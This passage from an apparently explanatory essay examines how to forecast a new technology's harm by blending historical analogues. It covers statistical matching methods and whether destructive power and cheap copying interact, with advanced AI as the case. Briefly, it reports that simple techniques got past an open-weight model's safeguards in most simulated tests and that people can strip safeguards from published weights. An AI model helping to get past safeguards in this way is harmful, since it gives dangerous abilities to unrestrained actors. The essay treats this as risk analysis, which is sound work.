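Unlike the average, the additive sum needs a baseline technology that is low on both attributes. Many technologies qualify, such as the refrigerator, which can't destroy a city and takes steel, a compressor and a factory to reproduce. But the baseline should also resemble the donors in everything except the two attributes, because the sum treats any other difference as an effect of those attributes. If refrigerators do less harm than software partly because criminals have little use for them, the sum counts that part of the difference as an effect of cheap copying.

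No single technology resembles both nuclear weapons and software in this way. The natural comparison for a nuclear weapon is a conventional bomb, which also takes materials to copy but does far less damage. The natural comparison for a spreadsheet program might be a mechanical calculator, which does some of the same work but has to be made in a factory.

A forecaster can use each comparison separately and see whether the answers agree. Suppose the conventional bomb's harm is 5 in the invented units and the calculator's is 15. Adding the difference between the nuclear weapon and the conventional bomb to software's harm gives 40 + (30 − 5) = 65. Adding the difference between software and the calculator to the nuclear weapon's harm gives 30 + (40 − 15) = 55. The answers would be identical if destructive power and ease of copying were the only things that mattered, so the gap of 10 is a rough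 sign of how much the other differences matter.

Real figures could produce much worse disagreements. Nuclear weapons have a record of zero yearly deaths in war since 1945, so subtracting the conventional bomb's record gives a negative number, and greater destructive power would count in the sum as saving lives. With refrigerators as the baseline, the effect would be close to zero. Neither figure would be a good reason to think a weapon that millions of people could copy is safe.

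In the invented example, the forecast is 70 minus the baseline's harm, so a baseline of 0 gives 70, a baseline of 10 gives 60 and a baseline of 25 gives 45. At a baseline of 35, the sum is no higher than the average. Choosing a different baseline technology changes the forecast because it replaces one history with another. Changing the reference category in a regression, such as which age group to leave out, only relabels the same data, and Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026) confirm in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* that it doesn't change the predictions.

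Pickett and colleagues also show that the choice of reference category affects the results of synthetic control. In a small example, a common version of the method gives an unrelated characteristic a weight of 28%, 46% or 25%, depending on which of three categories the researcher leaves out as the reference. A forecaster who averages instead of adding therefore still makes arbitrary choices, but they affect the forecast less because the average must stay between 30 and 40.

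Abadie recommends leaving out comparison cases that suffered large shocks that the target would not have suffered. This matters especially for the baseline, because its errors enter the sum at full size and with the opposite sign. If an unrelated accident raised the baseline's recorded harm by 10, the forecast for the new technology would fall by 10. A baseline can't resemble the target on destructive power or copying, but it can come from the same period, have similar users and have its harm recorded in the same way.

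Forecasters can't remove the forecast's dependence on the baseline, but they can show how large it is by publishing forecasts for several plausible baselines. If plausible baselines in the example ranged from 5 to 20, the additive forecast would fall from 65 at the lowest baseline to 50 at the highest. If the target's true harm were 100, the apparent size of the interaction would rise from 35 to 50. A critic and a defender could therefore agree on the harm from nuclear weapons, software and the new technology, and still disagree about how strongly the new technology's attributes interact.

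## The objection that destructive power and cheap copying change each other's effects

In the example of the four invented technologies, the interaction added 40 to the harm of the technology with both attributes. Critics of additive mixing think the interaction is large in real technologies too, though they rarely use that word. They claim that a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could copy would be far more dangerous than its power and its ease of copying suggest separately.

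### Joy, Bostrom and Amodei

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made this claim in *Wired* in 2000. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and protected information. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither, so that individuals and small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He described this destructiveness as "hugely amplified by the power of self-replication", which implies that the two attributes interact and reinforce each other.

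Joy also observed that biological weapons take an enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate afterwards. He praised the United States for giving them up and attributed the decision to this fact. Advanced AI is similarly hard to create and easy to copy.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) turned the claim into a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

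Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it. If governments had closed the physics departments, the banned researchers would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out and told others. After losing a few cities, governments might have found the will to confiscate glass and batteries, but glass would still have been everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

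The imagined bomb is as powerful as the real one and differs only in how easy it is to make. If Szilard had instead found an easy way to make a doorbell, very little would have changed. So ease and destructive power interact in this story.

Bostrom adds that the more destructive a single incident is, the harder it can be to cause and still endanger civilisation. He compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction, but if it is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

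This trade-off doesn't by itself prove that the attributes interact. A student who needs 100 points from two exams can make up for a bad result in one with a good result in the other, even though the points simply add. Bostrom gives a better reason to expect more than a sum when he explains how easily made nuclear weapons would devastate the world. Hundreds of people might each destroy a city, together causing destruction that one person could hardly cause alone. The total damage is then the damage each person does multiplied by the number of people who do it.

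Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two seldom occur in the same person. Someone who could release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually doesn't have the skill. An AI model that could guide anyone through the work would give that ability to the loner, who lacks the biologist's reasons for restraint.

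Amodei describes this as breaking the correlation between ability and motive. Although that correlation is among people, it helps explain how a technology's destructive power and cheap copying interact. Cheap copying would give a destructive ability to people who have no reason to be careful with it.

### How the combination would cause harm

The three accounts imply a common mechanism with five parts. The parts overlap, so a forecaster can't count them as five separate additions to harm. But each part requires a technology to be both destructive and cheap to copy, and the two donors, nuclear weapons and ordinary software, each had only one of these attributes.

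Cheap copying first increases the number of people and organisations that have a technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons and, according to Bostrom, no other kind of organisation is believed ever to have had one. There has therefore never been a period in which thousands of people owned a nuclear bomb. Software such as spreadsheets did spread to millions of people, but a spreadsheet can do little damage whoever has it.

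As the number of holders grows, the outcome depends less on the typical holder and more on the least restrained one. Bostrom expects that in any large population a few people would use a city-destroying weapon, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because one such person with a sufficiently destructive technology is enough to cause the catastrophe. Nuclear history contains little evidence about such people, because only governments with countries to lose have held the weapons. Software has always had malicious users, but they have had little destructive power.

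Deterrence also weakens, because it depends on knowing whom to punish. Many nuclear strategists think the Cold War became more stable once each superpower could retaliate, and each knew where an attack would come from. A weapon that anyone could copy might come from anyone, and nuclear deterrence has never had to work against an anonymous owner. Amodei recalls that the bomber Theodore Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Some attackers would not care about punishment even if they were certain to be caught. Software attackers are often anonymous too, but the world could tolerate leaving them undeterred because their attacks did not destroy cities. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) mentions the "I love you" virus, which spread from a student's computer in Manila and crippled computers around the world.

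Controlling scarce materials stops working too. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear control system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They find nothing in AI that corresponds to plutonium or enriched uranium. In the nuclear case, that scarcity provided much of the protection. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls a warning from Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, that the rest of a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple for someone who already had the plutonium. A forecaster who estimates the effect of destructive power from nuclear history therefore includes the effect of controlling materials in the estimate. Software had no such material, but nobody needed to control software.

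Finally, nobody can recall a leaked copy. The superpowers could dismantle nuclear warheads, and the world's total fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2026. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, which anyone can copy if the developer publishes them. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can then remove the model's safeguards and run it on unmonitored private systems. Software publishers can't recall their programs either, but this seldom matters when the programs are harmless.

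### The missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's paper when it first circulated, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He noted that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

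Hanson also quoted two people who shared his doubts. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small groups.

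This is a good reply to the claim that the danger has already been rising for decades, but a weaker one to the claim that a new combination of attributes would be dangerous. No technology on Hanson's list was both hugely destructive and almost free to copy. In the invented example, the interaction adds only 2.5 to the harm of a technology that scores 0.25 on both attributes, and real records are probably too noisy to show an effect that small.

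Critics still can't dismiss the missing trend entirely. If they expect no sign of the interaction until a technology has both attributes in full, nobody can test their view before it is too late to matter. Planes, laboratories and computers did give small groups some extra power, so the lack of a visible trend is weak evidence against a very large interaction.

### Whether societies would adapt

Brown and Duguid accept that self-replication is a real threat, but they object that Joy extrapolated from technology alone. In their view, technologies and societies shape each other, and forecasters who ignore this are often badly wrong. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted uranium-powered homes and cars. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Technical problems, public protest and regulation limited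 nuclear power's growth.

They make a similar point about copying. Nothing replicates without a suitable environment, which people can change. Hand washing and sanitary rules slow the spread of germs. Computer owners can disconnect their machines from a network that is spreading a virus, or use the same network to get countermeasures.

A defender of composites could point out that the donors' histories already include such adaptation, but each adaptation suited the technology that prompted it. The small number of nuclear states is partly the result of treaties, which could restrict uranium because it was scarce. Software companies have spent decades fixing security flaws, and they could wait for an attack before fixing a flaw because the first attack was survivable. A technology that was both destructive and easy to copy would undermine both approaches. Societies would probably develop new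 ones, but the donors' histories contain no evidence of how well these would work.

Bostrom claims that devastation becomes extremely likely only if the world keeps its limited capacity for policing and global cooperation, which leaves room for societies to adapt. The interaction between destructive power and ease of copying therefore depends on how well governments can intervene. For the worst technologies, he considers an extreme adaptation in which everyone wears a device that continuously uploads video and sound for computers to check. This could cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. A society that did this might avoid the harm but lose a great deal of freedom.

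Brown and Duguid's own forecasts also call for caution. In 2001 they wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. Their warning against extrapolation was sound, but it applies equally to forecasts that a technology will remain harmless.

### How far AI has both attributes

Bostrom could stipulate that his imaginary bomb was both powerful and easy to make, but how destructive AI is and how easy it is to copy are empirical questions.

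Ease of copying depends first on whether the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The most capable models are closed, so a dangerous new ability usually becomes easy to copy only once an open-weight model has it too.

Open-weight models now take months to catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true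 gap could be longer.

The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared models on cybersecurity and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's tests of slightly older models put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

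These lags weaken the objection in any given month, because the most powerful AI and the easiest AI to copy are different models. They matter less over several years. If a certain level of ability is enough for mass destruction, a half-year lag only delays when anyone can copy a model with that ability. Companies could prevent this by no longer publishing the weights of their best models.

A copy of the weights is also not enough to run a large model. That takes specialised chips, which Horowitz and Kahn consider the closest thing AI has to uranium. Most of these chips are in a few places. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But Horowitz and Kahn doubt that governments can control chips as tightly as uranium, and cite reports of large-scale smuggling.

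Chips are a serious obstacle only to someone who needs a lot of them. AISI had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and about $1 with a weaker open-weight model, which almost anyone could afford. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 steps. Amodei's picture of powerful AI involves millions of copies working at once, on the same computing resources that trained the model. Someone who stole the weights but had only a few chips could not run that many copies. A composite should therefore treat the cost of running a model and the cost of copying it as separate attributes.

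AI's destructive power is harder to measure. Horowitz and Kahn stress that AI is not itself a weapon, and in 2025 they were unsure whether it would give unskilled people real help with weapons of mass destruction. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. An attacker would still need materials, and some may be easier to control than software. For example, companies that make genetic material to order could screen orders but often don't. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

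Amodei also raises an objection to his own argument, that people who could attack might not do so. A biological attack could infect the attacker, and the work might take months of patience that most disturbed people lack. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means become widely available, but he considers this "very flimsy protection" over several years and millions of people, because the motive has to arise only once.

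Defenders can copy AI too, which could make the interaction smaller or even beneficial. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* how Anthropic first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, arrived about five months later. Both attackers and defenders can download its weights, and Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison.

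Whether defenders can keep up probably depends on the kind of attack. Amodei is more hopeful about defending against cyberattacks than against biological ones. A disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a large scale. For the same AI model, the interaction between destructive power and copying could therefore be small when the outcome is damage to computers and large when it is deaths from disease.

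### What a thought experiment can establish

A thought experiment can show that an interaction is possible, even when there is no sign of it in the separate histories. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains in a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to release oxygen from carbon dioxide, so an intense spark and a little extra oxygen could start a self-sustaining fire that spreads across the sand. Even with perfect records of the sand and the air, the inhabitants could not predict this without understanding the chemistry.

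The "easy nukes" scenario shows the same possibility for technology. It changes how easy a bomb is to make and holds everything else fixed, which no historical comparison can do. But nobody observed the result, so Bostrom had to judge how physicists, governments and extortionists would behave. Nielsen's planet relies on known chemistry, but we have no equally reliable theory of how societies would respond to a bomb made of glass and batteries.

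Bostrom leaves open whether any technology would devastate civilisation by default, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none would. Nielsen describes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such a technology is extremely unlikely. He admits that speculation about easy methods of mass destruction is "not terribly convincing". A scientist could settle the matter by finding such a method, but Nielsen thinks scientists should resist the temptation.

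The size of the interaction depends on quantities that the story of Szilard and the piece of glass leaves open, such as the share of people who would use such a weapon whatever the consequences. Bostrom finds it plausible that this share is more than one in a million, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If it were one in a billion, there would be 8. Cities would be in danger either way, but the expected number of attacks would differ by a factor of a thousand.

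## Matching methods that allow for interactions

Some people accept that destructive power and cheap copying may reinforce each other but still want to use composite analogues. They propose matching the combination of attributes as well as each attribute alone.

Several statistical matching methods allow for interactions, but all of them work best with many donors, including at least a few close to the target. A forecaster of advanced AI doesn't have many donors or close ones.

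### Matching the product of two attributes

The most direct way to allow for an interaction between two attributes is to treat it as another attribute to match. The forecaster multiplies each donor's score on destructive power by its score on ease of copying, then looks for donor weights that match the target on both scores and on their product. *Synthetic Control* notes that the characteristics researchers match can include transformations of the raw data, so this needs no new method.

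The invented target scores 0.5 on both attributes, so the product of its scores is 0.25. An equal mix of the nuclear-like and software-like donors matches both scores, but the average of the donors' products is 0, and the mix forecasts a harm of 35 when the true harm is 45. If the pool also includes the baseline technology and a donor that scores 1 on both attributes and has a harm of 100, putting a quarter of the weight on each of the four technologies matches both scores and the product. The forecast is then (10 + 30 + 40 + 100) / 4 = 45, which equals the true harm.

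*The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* shows that when every attribute is either present or absent, weights that match every attribute and every product of attributes remove the bias completely, however strongly the attributes interact. This method only works if such weights exist.

No matching method that allows for interactions can match the target that scores 1 on both attributes. The product of its scores is 1, while the product is 0 for the nuclear-like donor, the software-like donor and the baseline. Any weighted sum of zeros is zero, so no weights can match the target, even if some are negative. Adding the product to the list of attributes to match doesn't change the forecast either. Every mix misses the product by the same amount, so the closest mix is the same as before, and its average is still 35.

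The forecaster does learn from the attempt that the additive sum matches both attributes exactly but misses their product by 1. To convert that mismatch into harm, the forecaster would have to multiply it by the interaction coefficient of 40, which these donors give no information about.

### Favouring donors close to the target

Nearest-neighbour matching doesn't require the forecaster to describe how the attributes interact. The forecaster measures how far each donor is from the target, picks the closest few and averages their outcomes with equal weights. Most smooth curves are nearly straight over a short distance, so averaging donors close to the target causes little interpolation bias even if the attributes interact. But the closest donors may all differ from the target in the same direction, which causes extrapolation bias.

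Kellogg and colleagues therefore blend the two methods in an estimator that they call matching and synthetic control:

forecast = φ × (nearest-neighbour forecast) + (1 − φ) × (synthetic control forecast)

They choose φ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the number of neighbours by testing predictions on earlier years. In their test on Spanish regions, they used data from 1960 to 1964 to predict 1965, then data from 1960 to 1965 to predict 1966, and so on up to 1969. They kept the settings with the smallest average squared error and used them to predict 1970 to 1997.

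The study matched the regions on 13 characteristics, including output per person, education, investment and population density, and left out three regions that synthetic control fitted badly. A blend of nearest-neighbour matching and synthetic control was slightly more accurate on average than either method alone, but the best method varied by region. In Valencia, matching missed by $174 per person a year, synthetic control by $259 and the blend by $171. In Catalonia, matching missed by $1,351 and synthetic control by $252, and the blend was close to the better method at $268. In the Canary Islands, the blend missed by $199, compared with $227 and $271 for the two methods alone.

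Practising on the 1960s did not always lead to the best settings. Choosing them with perfect hindsight would have cut the blend's average error from $261 to $173. If Kellogg and colleagues had used the same φ for every region, the best value would have been about 0.05, which is almost pure synthetic control.

Relying on the nearest cases can even reverse a conclusion. Kellogg and colleagues also estimated how much terrorism cost the Basque Country. Synthetic control put the loss at $580 per person a year. Nearest-neighbour matching, which averaged Catalonia and Cantabria, implied that terrorism had made the region $331 per person richer.

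Favouring close donors would not help in the invented example, because the nuclear-like and software-like donors are equally far from the target with both attributes. Nearest-neighbour matching gives a forecast of 30, 40 or their average of 35, and no choice of φ can take the blend outside that range. The forecaster also can't practise on earlier years of a technology that doesn't exist yet. When the list of attributes is long, even the nearest donor tends to be far from the target. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* warns that nearest-neighbour matching has a non-negligible bias with four or more characteristics.

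Penalised synthetic control, a related variant, keeps the usual weighted average but discourages weight on distant donors.

### Synthetic control for nonlinear outcomes

Tian also favours close donors but allows negative weights, so that the mix can match a target outside the donors' range. The method chooses weights wⱼ that sum to one and make the following total as small as possible:

(mismatch between the mix and the target)² + a × Σ|wⱼ|dⱼ + b × Σwⱼ²

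Here dⱼ is the distance between donor j and the target. The term with a penalises weight on distant donors, and the term with b penalises concentrating the weight on a few donors. The nearest donor gets all the weight if a is very large, and every donor gets the same weight if b is very large. To set a and b, Tian predicts each donor's later outcomes from the other donors and keeps the values that give the smallest error. That step needs no record of the target's own outcomes, which would suit a forecaster of new technology.

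Tian assumes that the outcome depends on a weighted sum of the attributes, through a function that either always rises or always falls. This allows for some interactions. If harm rises increasingly fast as the sum grows, one attribute adds more harm when another is high. But the assumption rules out interactions in which one attribute reverses the effect of another. For example, cheap copying might reduce the harm from a mostly protective technology but increase the harm from a dangerous one.

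Tian tested the method on artificial data, with 5,000 datasets for each setting. With outcomes scaled from 0 to 100, 25 donors and 15 earlier periods, ordinary synthetic control had an average bias of 1.99 when the outcome was nonlinear, and the new method reduced this to 0.92. It helped about as much when the outcome was linear, reducing the bias from 2.17 to 0.99. A version that didn't favour close donors had a bias of 0.94 on the nonlinear outcome. Most of the improvement therefore came from the more flexible weights, and very little from favouring close donors, which is the feature that deals with nonlinearity.

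The main application was to Hong Kong, where a 2019 proposal to allow extradition to mainland China set off a year of protests. Tian built a synthetic Hong Kong from 48 other economies, using quarterly output per person from 2011 to 2018. Ordinary synthetic control gave Argentina a weight of 12% and the United States none. The nonlinear method dropped Argentina and gave 13% to the United States, whose output per person was closer to Hong Kong's. Taiwan, Singapore and Switzerland had the largest weights.

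In the first quarter of 2020, Hong Kong's output per person was 11.27% below that of its synthetic counterpart. The gap was not statistically significant in the next two quarters, when the pandemic hit almost every economy, but it was 8.8% in the last quarter of the year. Tian warns that the pandemic may have distorted the results. The method would also overstate the damage if the protests drove business to Taiwan and Singapore, since both are donors.

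Allowing for nonlinearity produced a path very similar to that of ordinary synthetic control. In *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services* (2026), replacing the weighted average with a neural network reduced the squared error in estimating electricity demand by only about 1%, although the advantage grew when there were fewer donors. These results suggest that a plain weighted average is often good enough when the donors are similar and have long records.

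Tian's proof that the bias disappears requires donors nearly identical to the target. mlsynth's *Nonlinear Synthetic Control (NSC)*, the documentation for a software version of the method, advises against using it with about ten donors or fewer. If no donors are nearly identical to the target, it recommends finding more, because adjusting the settings won't help. It also advises against the method for outcomes that take only a few low values or often sit at a fixed minimum. Yearly deaths from nuclear weapons in war have been zero since 1945, so the method is a poor choice for predicting that kind of harm. It would be better suited to predicting how quickly a technology is adopted.

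### Finding a donor with both attributes

Every method so far depends on which donors are available, so a forecaster could look for the missing kind by asking which past technologies were both very destructive and cheap to copy, rather than scoring a list of famous ones. Each candidate also needs a usable record of the outcome and must reasonably resemble the target in other respects. Contagious weapons are an obvious group to check.

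A donor with only some of each attribute can still help estimate the interaction, but it becomes much less useful as its scores fall. Suppose a donor scores 0.7 on both attributes. Without an interaction, its harm would be 10 + 14 + 21 = 45, but its recorded harm is 64.6. Dividing the excess of 19.6 by the product of the two scores, 0.49, gives the correct interaction coefficient of 40. If the recorded harm is wrong by 1, the coefficient is wrong by about 2.

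If the donor scores only 0.2 on both attributes, the product of its scores is 0.04 and its excess harm is 1.6. Dividing the excess harm by the product still gives a coefficient of 40, but now an error of 1 in the recorded harm changes the coefficient by 25. If the record understated the harm by 1.6, the estimated interaction would be zero. Historical estimates of harm are rarely accurate enough for this calculation.

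Even a donor with both attributes in full is only one case. If it was unusually harmful because it appeared during a war, the forecaster would mistake the effect of the war for an interaction. The composite would also depend heavily on a single precedent, and forecasters would again argue over whether it was the right one.

### How much data an interaction requires

A forecaster who doesn't know which attributes interact might match the product of every pair. Eight attributes form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so there would be 36 quantities to match, including the attributes themselves. By Tian's count, an exact match generally takes at least one more donor than there are quantities, even with negative weights, so the forecaster would need at least 37 technologies. Adding all products of three or more attributes would raise the number of quantities to 255.

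*The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* describes the common compromise of matching the attributes exactly and their products only approximately. This makes sense if interactions are smaller than main effects. (An attribute's main effect is its effect on the outcome, averaged over the levels of the other attributes.) But critics of composites deny that the interactions are small, so a forecaster who adopts the compromise assumes the critics are wrong. The forecaster could instead match a single product that there is good reason to worry about, such as destructive power times ease of copying. There would then be no long list of products to match, but there would still be no donor with both attributes.

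Even one interaction is hard to estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose a researcher has N cases, split equally among four groups: neither attribute, only the first, only the second, and both. Let σ be the typical spread of outcomes within a group.

The main effect of an attribute is the difference between two averages, each over N/2 cases. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is

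√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the effect of one attribute when the other is present, minus its effect when the other is absent. Calculating it takes four averages, each over only N/4 cases, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction estimate therefore has twice the standard error of the main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, its size relative to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the main effect takes 4² = 16 times as many cases.

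Suppose a forecaster has 20 technologies, five in each group. The standard error is about 0.45σ for a main effect and 0.89σ for the interaction. A main effect of 1.25σ would have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. An interaction half that size would have only a 10% chance, and raising that to 80% would take 320 technologies. Gelman calculates that interaction estimates that did reach significance would overstate the interaction by a factor of more than three on average.

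Assuming five technologies in each group is generous. If only one of the 20 had both attributes and the others were spread evenly across the other three groups, the interaction's standard error would rise to about 1.2σ. If none had both, the forecaster could not estimate the interaction at all.

The factor of 16 applies if the interaction is half the size of the main effect, but critics expect the interaction to be larger. If it is as large as the main effect, the factor falls to 4, and if it is twice as large, the researcher needs no extra cases. In the invented example, destructive power adds 20 to the harm when copying is hard and 60 when copying is easy. The main effect is the average of these, 40, and the interaction is the difference between them, also 40, so the factor is 4. Twenty technologies might be enough to detect a very large interaction if several of them had both attributes.

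Gelman's advice is to accept that estimates of interactions will be highly uncertain, not to assume that interactions are zero. A forecaster could follow this advice by publishing forecasts for a range of interaction coefficients instead of a single forecast.

### Close fit and accurate forecasts

Adding products and penalties gives forecasters more versions of a composite to choose from. Pickett and colleagues tested whether forecasters should choose the version that fits best. They simulated data resembling American employment figures from around 1982, when Alaska began paying its residents a yearly dividend. They created 1,000 datasets for each of eight scenarios, and every dataset covered 50 simulated years before the policy and 50 after. Because they had set the policy's true effect, they could measure the error in each estimate.

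They applied nine versions of synthetic control and related methods to each dataset, then ranked the methods by how closely they fitted the years before the policy and by how accurate their estimates were. The method with the closest fit most often ranked first for accuracy, but its third most common rank was last. The method with the second-closest fit was the most accurate more often, and the least accurate much less often.

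A close fit can mislead. Suppose the target's outcome is normally 1 and every donor's is normally 0, with random variation from year to year, and the researcher has only one earlier year to match. With enough donors, some will have been near 1 that year by chance, and a mix of those donors fits perfectly. In later years the mix returns to about 0, while the target stays at about 1.

In real data, too, close early fit is only weakly connected to low error later. In the Spanish test, Andalusia had the closest fit before 1970 but the second-largest error afterwards. Synthetic control fitted Cantabria worst before 1970, with an error of $91, but its error afterwards was only $116 a year.

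The artificial outcomes in the Alaskan study were linear, and Pickett and colleagues leave nonlinear ones to future research. Fit could easily be a worse guide when attributes interact, because interpolation bias remains even when the match is perfect. A poor fit is still a useful warning.

Pickett and colleagues also criticise researchers for choosing whichever set of characteristics gives the closest fit. A forecaster would make this mistake by dropping the product of destructive power and ease of copying because no mix can match it. The composite would appear to fit better, but its forecast would not change.

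## The argument that large interactions are rare

There have been too few technologies in history to measure how their attributes interact, but other fields have far more data. Engineers, software companies and biologists have tested thousands of pairs of factors, separately and together. Defenders of additive mixing argue that large interactions are rare in these data. They conclude that a forecaster with no special knowledge of two attributes should expect their effects to roughly add, and that a critic should show why a particular pair is different.

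### Factorial experiments

In a factorial experiment, researchers test every combination of several factors. An engineer who wants a stronger glue joint might try two temperatures, two pressures and two drying times, which makes eight combinations. Testing all eight shows the main effect of each factor, the interaction of each pair, and the three-factor interaction, which is how much one pair's interaction depends on the third factor.

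In *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (2006), Li, Sudarsanam and Frey reanalysed 113 sets of results from 46 factorial experiments, some of which had more than one outcome. They counted an effect as active if it stood out clearly from the noise. 41% of main effects were active, compared with 11% of two-factor interactions and 6.8% of three-factor interactions. The median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction.

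That ratio supports additivity less than it seems to, because experimenters usually define an interaction as half the difference between one factor's effects at the two levels of the other. If an interaction is instead the whole difference, as in the example of the four invented technologies, the ratio falls from four to two.

Suppose that two attributes each have a main effect of 40 and that their interaction is 20. Each attribute alone adds 30 to the baseline's harm, and the two together add 80. The additive sum predicts an increase of 60, which falls short of the true increase by a quarter. In the example of the four invented technologies, it fell short by 40 out of 90, or 44%.

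An error of a quarter would be tolerable for many purposes. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on the reference class. If the typical interaction were the only problem, a forecaster of yearly harm would have larger sources of error to worry about, such as the choice of reference class.

But the 11% figure includes many pairs of factors that hardly matter. When both factors had active main effects, their interaction was active 33% of the time, and when neither did, it was active 0.48% of the time. Forecasters choose attributes such as destructive power and ease of copying for a composite because they expect them to matter, so 33% is a better starting point than 11%.

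The direction of the interactions also supports the critics. Of the 63 active interactions classified by direction, 52 reinforced the main effects, meaning that two factors that each raised the outcome, for instance, raised it by more together than the sum of their separate effects. If the same proportion applies when both factors are active, a pair of active factors has about a 27% chance of an active interaction that reinforces the main effects.

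Even a low rate per pair can produce many interactions. At the overall rates of 41% for main effects and 11% for two-factor interactions, a forecaster who used eight attributes, which form 28 pairs, should expect about 3.3 active main effects and 3.1 active interactions. Most technologies described by eight attributes would therefore have a few pairs that interact noticeably, even though most pairs would not.

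### Simultaneous tests of software

Software companies test changes with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign some users to one version of a product and the rest to another. A large company runs hundreds of these tests a day, and the same person is often in several at once.

Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* gives an example of two tests that could interact. One test changes the text of an advertisement from black to red, and another changes the background from grey to red. Either change alone leaves the advertisement readable, but a user who gets both sees red text on a red background.

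To find out how common such cases are, Microsoft examined four major products, each with hundreds of daily tests on millions of users. For every pair of tests running on one chosen day for each product, it checked whether the effect of one test on each performance measure depended on which version of the other a user saw. Some of these hundreds of thousands of checks would look significant by chance, so Microsoft corrected for their number.

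It detected no interactions in three of the products. In the fourth, it detected them in 0.002% of the combinations of a test pair and a measure. None of these was a clear reversal, in which a change helped users who saw one version of the other test and harmed those who saw the other version. The product group did not keep apart tests that it suspected would interact, so such screening does not explain the low rate.

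Correcting for so many checks makes small interactions hard to detect. Microsoft acknowledges that it might have missed an interaction in which a change had a 10% effect with one version of another test and an 11% effect with the other. A difference that small seldom matters to a company that is only deciding whether to release a feature. It would seldom matter to a forecaster of new technology either, since the dispute is about large interactions.

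A more serious limitation is that most of these changes are small. A new order for search results or a different layout probably has little effect on its own, and the factorial experiments suggest that pairs of weak factors almost never interact. The Microsoft result is therefore good evidence about minor changes to a finished product, but it provides little evidence about two attributes that would each transform a technology.

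### Genes activated in pairs

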